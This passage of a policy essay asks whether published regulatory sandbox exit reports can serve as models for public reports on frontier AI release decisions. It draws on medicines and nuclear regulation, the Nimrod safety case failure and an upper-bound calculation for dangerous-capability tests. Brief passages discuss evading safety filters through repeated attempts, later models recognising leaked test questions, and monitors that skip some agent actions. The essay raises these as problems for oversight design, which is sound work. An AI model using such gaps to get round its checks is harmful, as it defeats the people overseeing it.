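Early demand for places was high in both Britain and Norway. The ICO counted 65 applications for ten places in its first round, although Biometric Update's *Biometric travel and reducing algorithmic bias among projects chosen for UK ICO* reported 64 at the time. Demand in Norway fell after the first two rounds.

| Application round | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
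|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2019 | 65 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Norway, January 2021 | 25 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Norway, September 2021 | 21 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Norway, March 2022 | 11 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Norway, February 2023 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Spain, winter 2024–25 | 44 | 12 | 3.7 |

The publication rule probably doesn't explain the decline in Norwegian applications, since it was the same in every round. Datatilsynet blamed weaker publicity and, for the third round, a narrower description of the projects it wanted. Agenda Kaupang understood that applications to other European sandboxes had fallen too.

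*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) gives the Spanish figures. Spain promised participants permanent confidentiality for business secrets and other information they provided, but it had no more applications per place than Norway's third round. The comparison is rough because Spain's sandbox was for high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't support the idea that a regulator needs to promise confidentiality to fill its places.

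The stronger objection is that the businesses in a sandbox have less to lose from openness than a frontier developer would. Foreign regulators often asked Norwegian officials why a business would join a sandbox that offered no exemptions and required openness. The officials were not very worried, because most of their projects were still being planned and had revealed nothing "horrific". Of the first 16 projects, 13 had some connection with the public sector. A frontier developer, by contrast, would have a finished model, competitors waiting to read about it, and a lot of money at stake.

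Ahern expects some companies to stay away because they may not want to show their algorithms to an authority that also deals with their competitors, or to reveal how far they are from complying with the law. Ahern also cites anecdotal evidence that large companies with good lawyers may feel they don't need a sandbox. One Norwegian participant told Agenda Kaupang that larger businesses could be wary of talking to the regulator.

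There are exceptions. Helse Bergen, a Norwegian hospital trust, entered with a finished model for predicting which patients would return to hospital, but it was not competing for sales. Bet365, William Hill, Flutter and other gambling companies went through the British sandbox together, as did a group of banks that wanted to share information about financial crime. These rivals were building shared systems, so openness gave none of them an obvious advantage over the others. Meta went through the British sandbox alone and the ICO published a report, but the project was about measuring advertising, not the dangers of an AI model.

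Frontier developers also have less to gain. In an ICO survey of eight participants, two estimated that the sandbox had saved them £100,000 to £499,999, and two others estimated £20,000 to £49,999. Those savings matter to a start-up but make little difference to a company with billions in revenue. Allen notes that acceptance into a financial sandbox may also act as a stamp of approval that helps young firms raise money. The largest AI companies can raise money without it.

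Government officials who spoke to Agenda Kaupang gave a good reason for publishing everything: free advice from a regulator should not give participants a competitive advantage. Among frontier developers, though, publishing everything would put a volunteer at a disadvantage, because its rivals could study its safety reasoning and publish none of their own.

The premise holds for small companies, public bodies and rivals working on a shared problem. Frontier developers would probably need a legal duty that applied to all of them.

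### Whether publication makes companies less candid

A company can take part and still say very little. Sandboxes depend on participants trusting the regulator enough to admit problems, and one Norwegian official thought Norwegians' trust in the public sector helped. An American company that expects lawsuits may be more guarded, because an admission in a public report could become evidence against it.

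An EU authority that suspends a company's sandbox tests must tell the AI Office. Ahern thinks the prospect of exposing such problems may deter companies from joining a sandbox. The worry is partly about exposing problems to the regulator, so keeping the exit report private would not remove it.

There is also evidence that participants can be candid when their work is made public. The ICO observed that the participants who were frankest about their difficulties seemed to gain the most useful insights, even though exit reports were part of the arrangement. This was its own staff's impression, however, and organisations that understand their problems may be both franker and better at using advice. In Norway, several private companies said they had wanted to appear in webinars and podcasts about their projects, partly for the publicity. Participants also valued having a partner who challenged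 their assumptions.

Publication could affect what a company tells the regulator, what the regulator tells the public, or both. The ICO can protect companies' openness with it by agreeing to keep particular facts confidential, but the published report then reveals less. No available study compares similar projects with and without publication. The EU's sandboxes could make such a study possible, since some of their exit reports will be public and others private, but researchers would need access to the private ones.

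It is reasonable to worry that publication makes sandbox participants less candid, but the evidence doesn't show that it has. A frontier AI reviewer could reduce the risk by keeping some details confidential and penalising companies that withhold important facts from it.

### Premise 4: the author is competent and independent

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator starts to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. Ranchordas and Vinci see a risk of this in the close collaboration that sandboxes require. Allen considers the conditions in financial sandboxes "highly conducive" to it. A regulator may spend months learning about a technology from the company that sells it, and come to see the problem as the company does. Paul and Åm suggest that Datatilsynet's critical distance could shrink as it gets used to dialogue.

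How regulators measure success can add to the pressure. The ICO reports that participants' satisfaction has consistently been 90 per cent, and that 13 participants gave its team an average of 9.7 out of 10 during the planning phase. These scores can show whether staff are helpful and clear. But a regulator that judged its sandbox mainly by them would have a reason not to disappoint participants, even though it should sometimes disappoint a company with a dangerous product.

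Datatilsynet's record provides some reassurance. The Norwegian labour ministry, which is responsible for NAV, contributed 1 million kroner to the sandbox in 2021 and 1.2 million in 2022, but Datatilsynet still published its doubts about NAV's model. Before approving a report, it also consults an outside group with members from the equality ombud, a computing research institute, a technology workers' association and the state innovation agency.

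Expertise is the more immediate problem, since some participants knew more about the technology than Datatilsynet did. The regulator normally gives each project a half-time manager and two other staff, such as a lawyer and a technologist. Some project managers were firmly against running another project. Allen reports that financial sandboxes cost more to run than expected in many countries, and a team able to assess frontier models would probably cost far more.

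Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR have the technical skills that privacy regulators lack, but both depend on developers' cooperation, and METR has sometimes needed permission to publish. Such a reviewer has a reason to be cautious even if the company never complains, because losing access would end its work. A privacy regulator can use its legal powers if a company stops cooperating.

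None of these bodies combines strong technical skills with guaranteed access and full control over publication. A legislature could create one that does, or give AISI the legal rights it lacks. An international body would avoid having several countries review the same model, but financial regulators found cross-border work difficult. Their global network received 38 applications for joint testing from October 2020. Applicants had to meet the criteria of every country where they wanted to operate, and only two firms reached live tests.

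The premise is therefore false as a description of existing institutions, though it could serve as a requirement for a new one.

### Premise 5: the questions are alike

Most exit reports apply legal rules to a design that the participant has described. A reader who accepts the rules and the description can check the conclusion without seeing the product, as with the French regulator's advice on sensors in Paris stations.

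A safety case depends much more on prediction than an exit report usually does. A developer arguing that its model won't sabotage code over the next six months is predicting how the model will behave on tasks that nobody has tested. Careful reasoning can't make up for unrepresentative tests. Some exit reports also involve prediction, such as those on tools for assessing domestic abuse or heart failure. These reports are the closest precedents for a safety case, but they also have the weakest published evidence.

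The two fields also differ in who sets the standard. A privacy regulator interprets a law that a parliament wrote, and a court can overrule the regulator's interpretation. Frontier developers largely set their own thresholds and then decide whether their models meet them. A developer reporting on a frontier model would therefore have to defend the threshold as well as the result. Exit reports offer little guidance on this, since regulators have tended not to settle questions such as how much inequality between groups is too much.

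The structure of the reasoning carries over better. In a Norwegian project on an AI assistant for filing public bodies' emails, Datatilsynet noted that permission to use the tool for archiving does not necessarily include permission to keep training it on those emails. Safety cases need the same distinction. Evidence that one version of a model is safe doesn't cover a version that has since learned from its users, and evidence about a chatbot doesn't cover an agent with access to a company's servers.

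Frontier developers can therefore copy the way a good exit report breaks a product into separate uses and states the conditions for each. They will have to use other examples, such as AISI's test reports, to learn how to present evidence about behaviour.

### Premise 6: authors can separate the secrets from the reasoning

An *information hazard* is true information that could help someone cause harm, such as a full account of a test involving biological weapons.

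The dangerous part of a safety report is often easy to remove. Suppose a developer reports that its filter missed 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests. A critic can calculate that someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97^50). The filter is therefore weak protection unless the developer also bans users after a few blocked requests. Attackers can also learn from the figure that repeated attempts are likely to work, but they could find that out by trying. The wording of the 30 missed requests would help them far more, and the developer can leave it out because the critic doesn't need it.

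In other cases the reasoning is dangerous to publish. A developer might consider a model safe because it fails at one step in making a weapon. Naming the step would tell a weapon maker where to seek human help, but without the name, readers would know only that the model fails somewhere important. An outside reviewer could confirm that the step is essential and that the tests were hard enough. The public would then have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence would be especially important.

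Trade secrets are usually less of an obstacle, because a safety argument can often describe the results of a company's training without revealing the method. For example, the company could publish how often its model refuses dangerous requests without explaining how it taught the model to refuse. The reasons for choosing a threshold should rarely have commercial value.

Another objection is that people will game whatever is public. West Yorkshire Police thought this was unlikely to happen with its domestic abuse tool, because suspects can't alter their crime records. But a chatbot user controls every word of a request, so details of the filter would be much more useful to someone trying to evade it. Descriptions of tests could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the tests. These are good reasons to keep test questions and monitoring rules private.

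They are weaker reasons to hide the threshold, since the developer already knows it and could aim just below it whether or not it is public. If it were published, outsiders could at least notice if one model after another scored slightly under it. Rivals might copy the most lenient published threshold, but critics could also compare thresholds and ask why one company's was so lenient.

Privacy law already makes similar distinctions. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority describes a planned channel for reporting suspected insurance fraud. The organisation behind it must give the public general information about how the channel uses personal data. But it may be exempt from informing a reported person if doing so would prevent or seriously hinder the exposure of fraud, which it must decide case by case.

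A frontier developer could follow the model of exit reports by publishing its general reasoning and justifying anything it withholds. This would work for most of a safety argument, but not where the dangerous detail is the main reason for believing the conclusion.

### Premise 7: reports can keep pace

Norwegian sandbox projects normally last three to six months, and some British ones have taken more than a year. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, the company would release 7 to 15 models during a single Norwegian project.

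If a regulator ran a four-and-a-half-month project for each model, it would soon have about 11 running at once for Google alone. With Datatilsynet's usual staffing, those projects would require 11 half-time managers and 22 other staff, and Datatilsynet had only 68 employees in 2023. Google may not keep up this pace, but its competitors release models too.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Datatilsynet's staff already start writing the report during a project, but they could speed up the internal approval that follows. The ICO stopped admitting participants in fixed groups after its first round and now accepts them when it has room. Narrower reviews can also be faster, as METR showed when it examined OpenAI's method for testing the gpt-oss models before their release.

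Reviewing one argument that covers several models would save more. If four models use the same filter and access rules, a reviewer could examine those safeguards once, then check for each new model whether anything the argument depends on has changed. Each new model would still need new capability tests, because abilities can jump between models, as AISI found when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra.

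A full exit report on every model is not realistic. A standing report with short updates might be, provided the reviewer begins before release, because a report that arrives later can improve only future decisions.

### What the surviving premises support

Together, the premises do not support copying the sandbox procedure for frontier models. Frontier developers have too little reason to volunteer, no existing body is fully equipped to write the reports, and the projects take too long. Legislators could address all three problems by requiring developers to take part, giving a well-staffed reviewer a right of access, and having each report cover several models.

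They would find the limits on the other premises harder to fix. Some reasoning will remain too dangerous to publish, and predictions about a model's behaviour will remain uncertain. The case for publication also depends partly on outsiders finding errors in the reports, but nobody has yet shown, from privacy sandboxes or elsewhere, that they would find many.

Allen argues that policymakers should ask whether a sandbox is appropriate before they discuss its design. A sandbox may not be appropriate for frontier AI, even if publishing reports is a good idea. The risk of capture comes mainly from the months a regulator and a company spend solving problems together on friendly terms. A legislature could instead require an outside reviewer to publish its reasoning about a release decision, without having the reviewer help develop the model.

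## What a public report on a frontier safety decision would need to contain

A public report on a release decision could keep the best parts of an exit report: the questions the reviewer examined, its advice, and the conditions it attached to each use of the product. To pass the five tests for a publicly auditable document, it would also need the threshold, the test results, the reviewer's objections, and an account of what the authors removed and why. Regulators already publish much of this information about two potentially lethal products, medicines and nuclear reactors.

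### Medicines: publishing refusals and disagreements

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for sale across the European Union. A company submits its trial results, a committee of experts weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks, and the European Commission decides whether to authorise it.

The European Medicines Agency must publish the committee's assessment report and its reasons for a favourable opinion, after deleting commercially confidential information. It must also provide a summary that the public can understand. EUPATI's *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)*, a page from a patient education programme, quotes this rule.

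According to EUPATI, the European Medicines Agency publishes a report whether an application succeeds or fails. *European Public Assessment Reports (EPAR)*, a table of what the agency publishes, also lists assessments of later changes to a medicine and reports on withdrawals, so a company can't count on keeping the reviewers' doubts private by withdrawing its application. The AI equivalent would be a report on a model that the developer held back or that the reviewer thought it should hold back. Without such reports, readers would see only approvals and couldn't tell what would lead the reviewer to object.

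In July 2024, the committee recommended against authorising lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, because it thought the drug slowed the disease too little to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after a re-examination, it recommended the drug for a narrower group that excluded people with two copies of a gene variant that raises this risk. A reviewer could likewise conclude that an AI model is too dangerous for the public but acceptable for a small group of vetted users.

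The comparison is limited because a patient who takes lecanemab gets both the benefit and the risk, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Benefits to users don't simply cancel harm to other people. If a developer relies on benefits, for example by arguing that a model will help defenders repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, the report should include that argument so that critics can dispute it.

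The committee also has to disclose disagreement, which exit reports usually leave out. Under the same EU regulation, if its members can't reach a consensus, their opinion must give the majority's position and the divergent ones, with the grounds for each.

Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* reports that, after decisions by the European Ombudsman, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said it did not consider trial data commercially confidential. EMA now goes beyond the legal minimum by publishing clinical data that companies submit. Outsiders can examine whether a drug worked while the company keeps its manufacturing methods secret. A frontier developer could similarly publish its test results without revealing its training methods.

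### Nuclear reactors: publishing the company's own argument

The EMA's reports mainly give the regulator's side. Britain's nuclear regulators also make the company publish its safety case. In a generic design assessment, they examine a reactor design before anyone builds it. The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec International SMR-300*, a public summary of one such assessment, explains that an early review lets the company fix problems before changes become expensive. Taking part is voluntary, but a company needs a licence to install a reactor.

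The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2018) requires the company to publish its safety, security and environmental documents on its own website, leaving out material that is commercially confidential, sensitive for security or subject to export controls. The company must also publish any updates and explain the design to people without technical training.

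Anyone can comment on the documents, either openly or anonymously through the regulators. The company gives each comment a reference number, copies it to the regulators and aims to reply within 30 days. If it can't answer fully, it should say as much as it can and explain why it left the rest out. The company may argue that a comment is irrelevant, but the regulators decide whether it has to reply. They then use the comments and replies in their own assessment.

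General Nuclear System, a company set up by Chinese and French energy firms, went through this process with its UK HPR1000 reactor. According to its *Step 3*, the company published draft safety documents, and ONR considered comments that arrived before 25 October 2019. The company grouped its answers by theme in *Common comment themes*. Some answers explain technical matters, such as how the reactor would release gas through a filter after a severe accident. But when people raised concerns about the Chinese and French owners, the company replied in part that both were "highly respected" and had excellent safety records, which is closer to public relations than to evidence.

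The company needs to answer only the comment as written, so a dissatisfied reader has to submit a new one. Public comments therefore can't replace a regulator that can insist on a proper answer. The company also made the first judgment about what to redact. For frontier AI, the reviewer should see every redaction and be able to reject it.

The documents stay online as long as the regulators' approval of the design is valid, a period of ten years under the 2018 rules. OpenAI, by contrast, removed a chart from a system card and left only a note saying so.

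The process is much too slow to copy for AI. In ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, the regulators set a target of two years for an assessment, not counting preparation. The Environment Agency's *GE Vernova Hitachi’s BWRX-300 completes Generic Design Assessment* describes a preparation phase that lasted a year. The regulators plan to publish simpler guidance by spring 2027 and are reviewing how they involve the public. They also learned that an assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and the company submits all its documents at the start, which would help an AI reviewer too.

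### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A company can write a long safety case without learning anything about its product. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the causes.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Haddon-Cave calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The people involved had assumed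 that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on aircraft safety cases, lists errors that crews or mechanics could have corrected:

- The safety case described a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire began, but there wasn't one.
- It stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
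- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

Few people at the fleet's base knew that the safety case existed, and the full file could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Wider access might have exposed the errors. A frontier developer could make the same kind of mistake. Its safety case might assume that a monitor checks everything an AI agent does, while the engineers on duty know that the monitor skips some actions at busy times. The developer should show those engineers the safety case before sending it to the reviewer.

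Haddon-Cave (2017) complained in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that trivial hazards often got as much attention in safety cases as catastrophic ones, and that auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming the system was safe. He also wanted their workings to be visible from the outside, like the pipes of the Pompidou Centre.

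The main way to keep an AI safety report from becoming a paperwork exercise would be to keep it short and put the unresolved problems first. The reviewers should also list the documents they have read. An honest list from QinetiQ would have shown that it had read none of BAE's reports.

### What 40 failures can show

Suppose a developer wants to release a fairly small model and has to decide whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous biological task. The model fails the task in all 40 attempts, and the developer concludes that it gives "no meaningful help".

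The 40 failures limit how high the model's true success rate could plausibly be. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^40. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is exactly 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 per cent

If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The rate may well be zero, but 40 trials can't establish that. The bound depends heavily on the number of trials:

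| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A system card's report of "no successes" could correspond to any row of this table. Even a 7.2 per cent success rate may not be reassuring, because someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 53 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.928^10), although an amateur might not be able to tell which attempt had worked.

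The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent what an attacker would try. If the developer ran eight versions of the task five times each, and the model always gave the same result on a given version, there would be only eight independent results, and the bound would be 31 per cent. Failure on an unusually hard version is also little evidence that the model would fail on an easier route to the same harm.

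Finally, the testers must have made a full effort to draw out the model's ability. If an attacker would have a search tool and the testers gave the model none, the bound applies to a weaker system than the attacker's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that better tools and prompting can raise a model's score to that of a significantly larger one. More trials would not correct this error, because even 299 runs of the weaker system would only give a more precise result for that system.

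### The same finding written three ways

In a system card, the developer might write:

> The model failed the biological task in our evaluations. We conclude that it provides no meaningful help with such tasks.

Readers learn the claim and can hold the company to it if someone later disproves it. They can't calculate the upper bound, because they don't know the number of trials, and they can't judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

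A regulator writing in the style of an exit report might put it this way:

> The developer told us that its model had not succeeded in its biological tests. We discussed the limits of these tests and advised the developer to document how it had tried to draw out the model's abilities. We also recommended repeating the tests if the model changed. The developer has updated its risk assessment.

Readers now know which weaknesses the regulator noticed and what it advised, and another developer could use the advice. But readers still can't check the conclusion or tell whether the updated assessment dealt with the problem.

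An auditable entry would be longer:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the developer offers the model through its own service, the model can't complete the task by itself often enough to help an attacker. |
| Threshold | The 95% upper bound on the success rate must be below 10%. The developer gave the reviewer this figure a week before testing. It had consulted six specialists: four supported 10% and two wanted 5%. |
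| Evidence | The model failed all 40 trials, one on each of 40 versions of the task, so the upper bound is 7.2%. It had web search and laboratory planning software, and its safeguards were off. |
| Assumptions | The 40 versions represent what an attacker would try. Four engineers working for three weeks drew out the model's full ability. Outsiders can't retrain the model. |
| Objections and answers | The reviewer objected that "no meaningful help" went too far, because the trials didn't test whether partial answers could help a person. The developer narrowed the claim. The reviewer also preferred a 5% threshold. The developer kept 10%, and they still disagree. |
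| Redactions | The developer removed the wording of the task and the name of one tool, which could help an attacker. The reviewer agreed. They removed no results. |
| Who saw the full file | Two biologists and a statistician, all named, read the task and the records of all 40 trials. |
| Review | The reviewer will look again within six months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or learns of a success. |

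With this entry, a reader can repeat the calculation and see that the result meets the developer's threshold but not the one that two of the specialists wanted, which would have required 59 failures in a row. A reader who thinks three weeks was too short can reject the conclusion for that reason. Researchers could also give the released model a harmless task of similar difficulty and see whether it does better than the developer found.

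Readers still can't check whether the 40 versions were realistic, because the wording is secret. They have to rely on the two biologists for that, but they at least know who the biologists are and what the biologists read.

The entry also shows a gap in the case for release. The narrower claim is about a model working alone, but most of the danger may come from a person who gets stuck and asks the model for help with one step. The developer would need a second entry on that risk, perhaps based on an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. Someone who read only the sentence in the system card would have no reason to suspect that this evidence was missing.

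### From one finding to a whole release decision

A full report would need an entry with these eight fields for every claim the decision depends on, and a short argument connecting the claims. Some fields need more detail than the example shows.

The threshold is the most important addition. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they decided this before the test. If the decision depends on several tests, the developer should give the rule for combining them, such as reaching the threshold on three tests out of five. A sentence like this would have cleared up the confusion over how OpenAI judged its gpt-oss models.

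Developers should also report what evidence would have changed their minds. A developer that can't think of any probably didn't base its decision on the tests. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for this evidence, but point out that a developer could follow their reporting standard and still have run poor tests. A reviewer's objections are therefore necessary even when the reporting is complete.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give dangerous details to an independent body, which would provide a statement for the report. The redaction log should record who made that statement, what kind of material is missing, and whether the missing material affects the conclusion. It should also include a date for reconsidering each redaction, since some of the dangers will pass.

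The report should give both a date for the next review and the events that would trigger one sooner. A developer can give a model access to a new tool the day after a review ends, and six months is a long time to wait for the next one. Each trigger should correspond to an assumption in the safety case. If the case assumes that outsiders can't retrain the model, a theft of its weights must reopen the case immediately.

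### Who should write it

The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the manufacturer. Haddon-Cave recommended that future cases be "home-grown", written by the armed forces and their regulator with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics. A frontier developer both builds and runs its model, so its own engineers know the most about how it could fail. Those engineers, rather than consultants, should write the safety case.

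They also have an interest in the result, so an outside reviewer should write a separate assessment and have the final say over its text. Medicines and nuclear regulators already divide the work this way. The ICO's exit reports combine the participant's account with the regulator's judgment, which can make the two hard to tell apart, as it did in the Onfido report.

It matters who chooses the reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside verification based on secure access to non-public information. It also notes that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses such information. A private reviewer that depends on the developer for its next contract would be open to the same influence, even if both sides acted in good faith.

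A public body with a legal right to see the evidence and publish its conclusions is probably the best choice to write the report. It could hire specialist testers such as METR or Irregular and name them in the report. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could do this if it had new legal powers. A public body has interests of its own, since a government may want to attract investment from AI companies or use their models for defence. The rule on divergent opinions in medicines regulation would help, because a reviewer who objected to a politically convenient conclusion could put the objection on record.

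### What it would cost

A report like this has no market price, so this is a rough estimate. If eight reviewers worked on it for three months, each costing $300,000 a year including overheads, it would cost $600,000. Even a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws would pay only about 0.12 per cent of its annual revenue for one report, or about half a per cent for four. Medicines and nuclear regulators charge the companies they assess, and an AI reviewer could do the same through a compulsory fee that doesn't depend on its conclusions.

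Much of the material for such a report already exists. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), several developers share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. McCaslin and colleagues also provide a three-page template for reporting these tests.

Better evidence would take more work than better reporting. To lower the upper bound in the example from 7.2 per cent to 1 per cent, the developer would need 259 more trials without a success. If a biologist took two hours to grade each one, grading would take 518 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. The developer might reasonably decide that a weak model with good safeguards doesn't need such a strict test, as long as it gives that reason in the report.

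Delay could cost more than either. A company that expects large sales from a new model would lose far more than $600,000 if the release were delayed by three months. The reviewer would therefore have to work alongside the developer's testers and update a standing report, and might sometimes have to publish with objections unresolved.

High spending does not guarantee quality. BAE took four years over the original Nimrod safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Consultancy fees for "Nimrod Safety Case 2" exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A legislature that set up an AI reviewer could ask it to publish a yearly count of its objections and of the claims, tests or safeguards that developers changed in response. If the reviewer raised hundreds of objections and developers changed nothing, the reports would probably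 not be worth the money.
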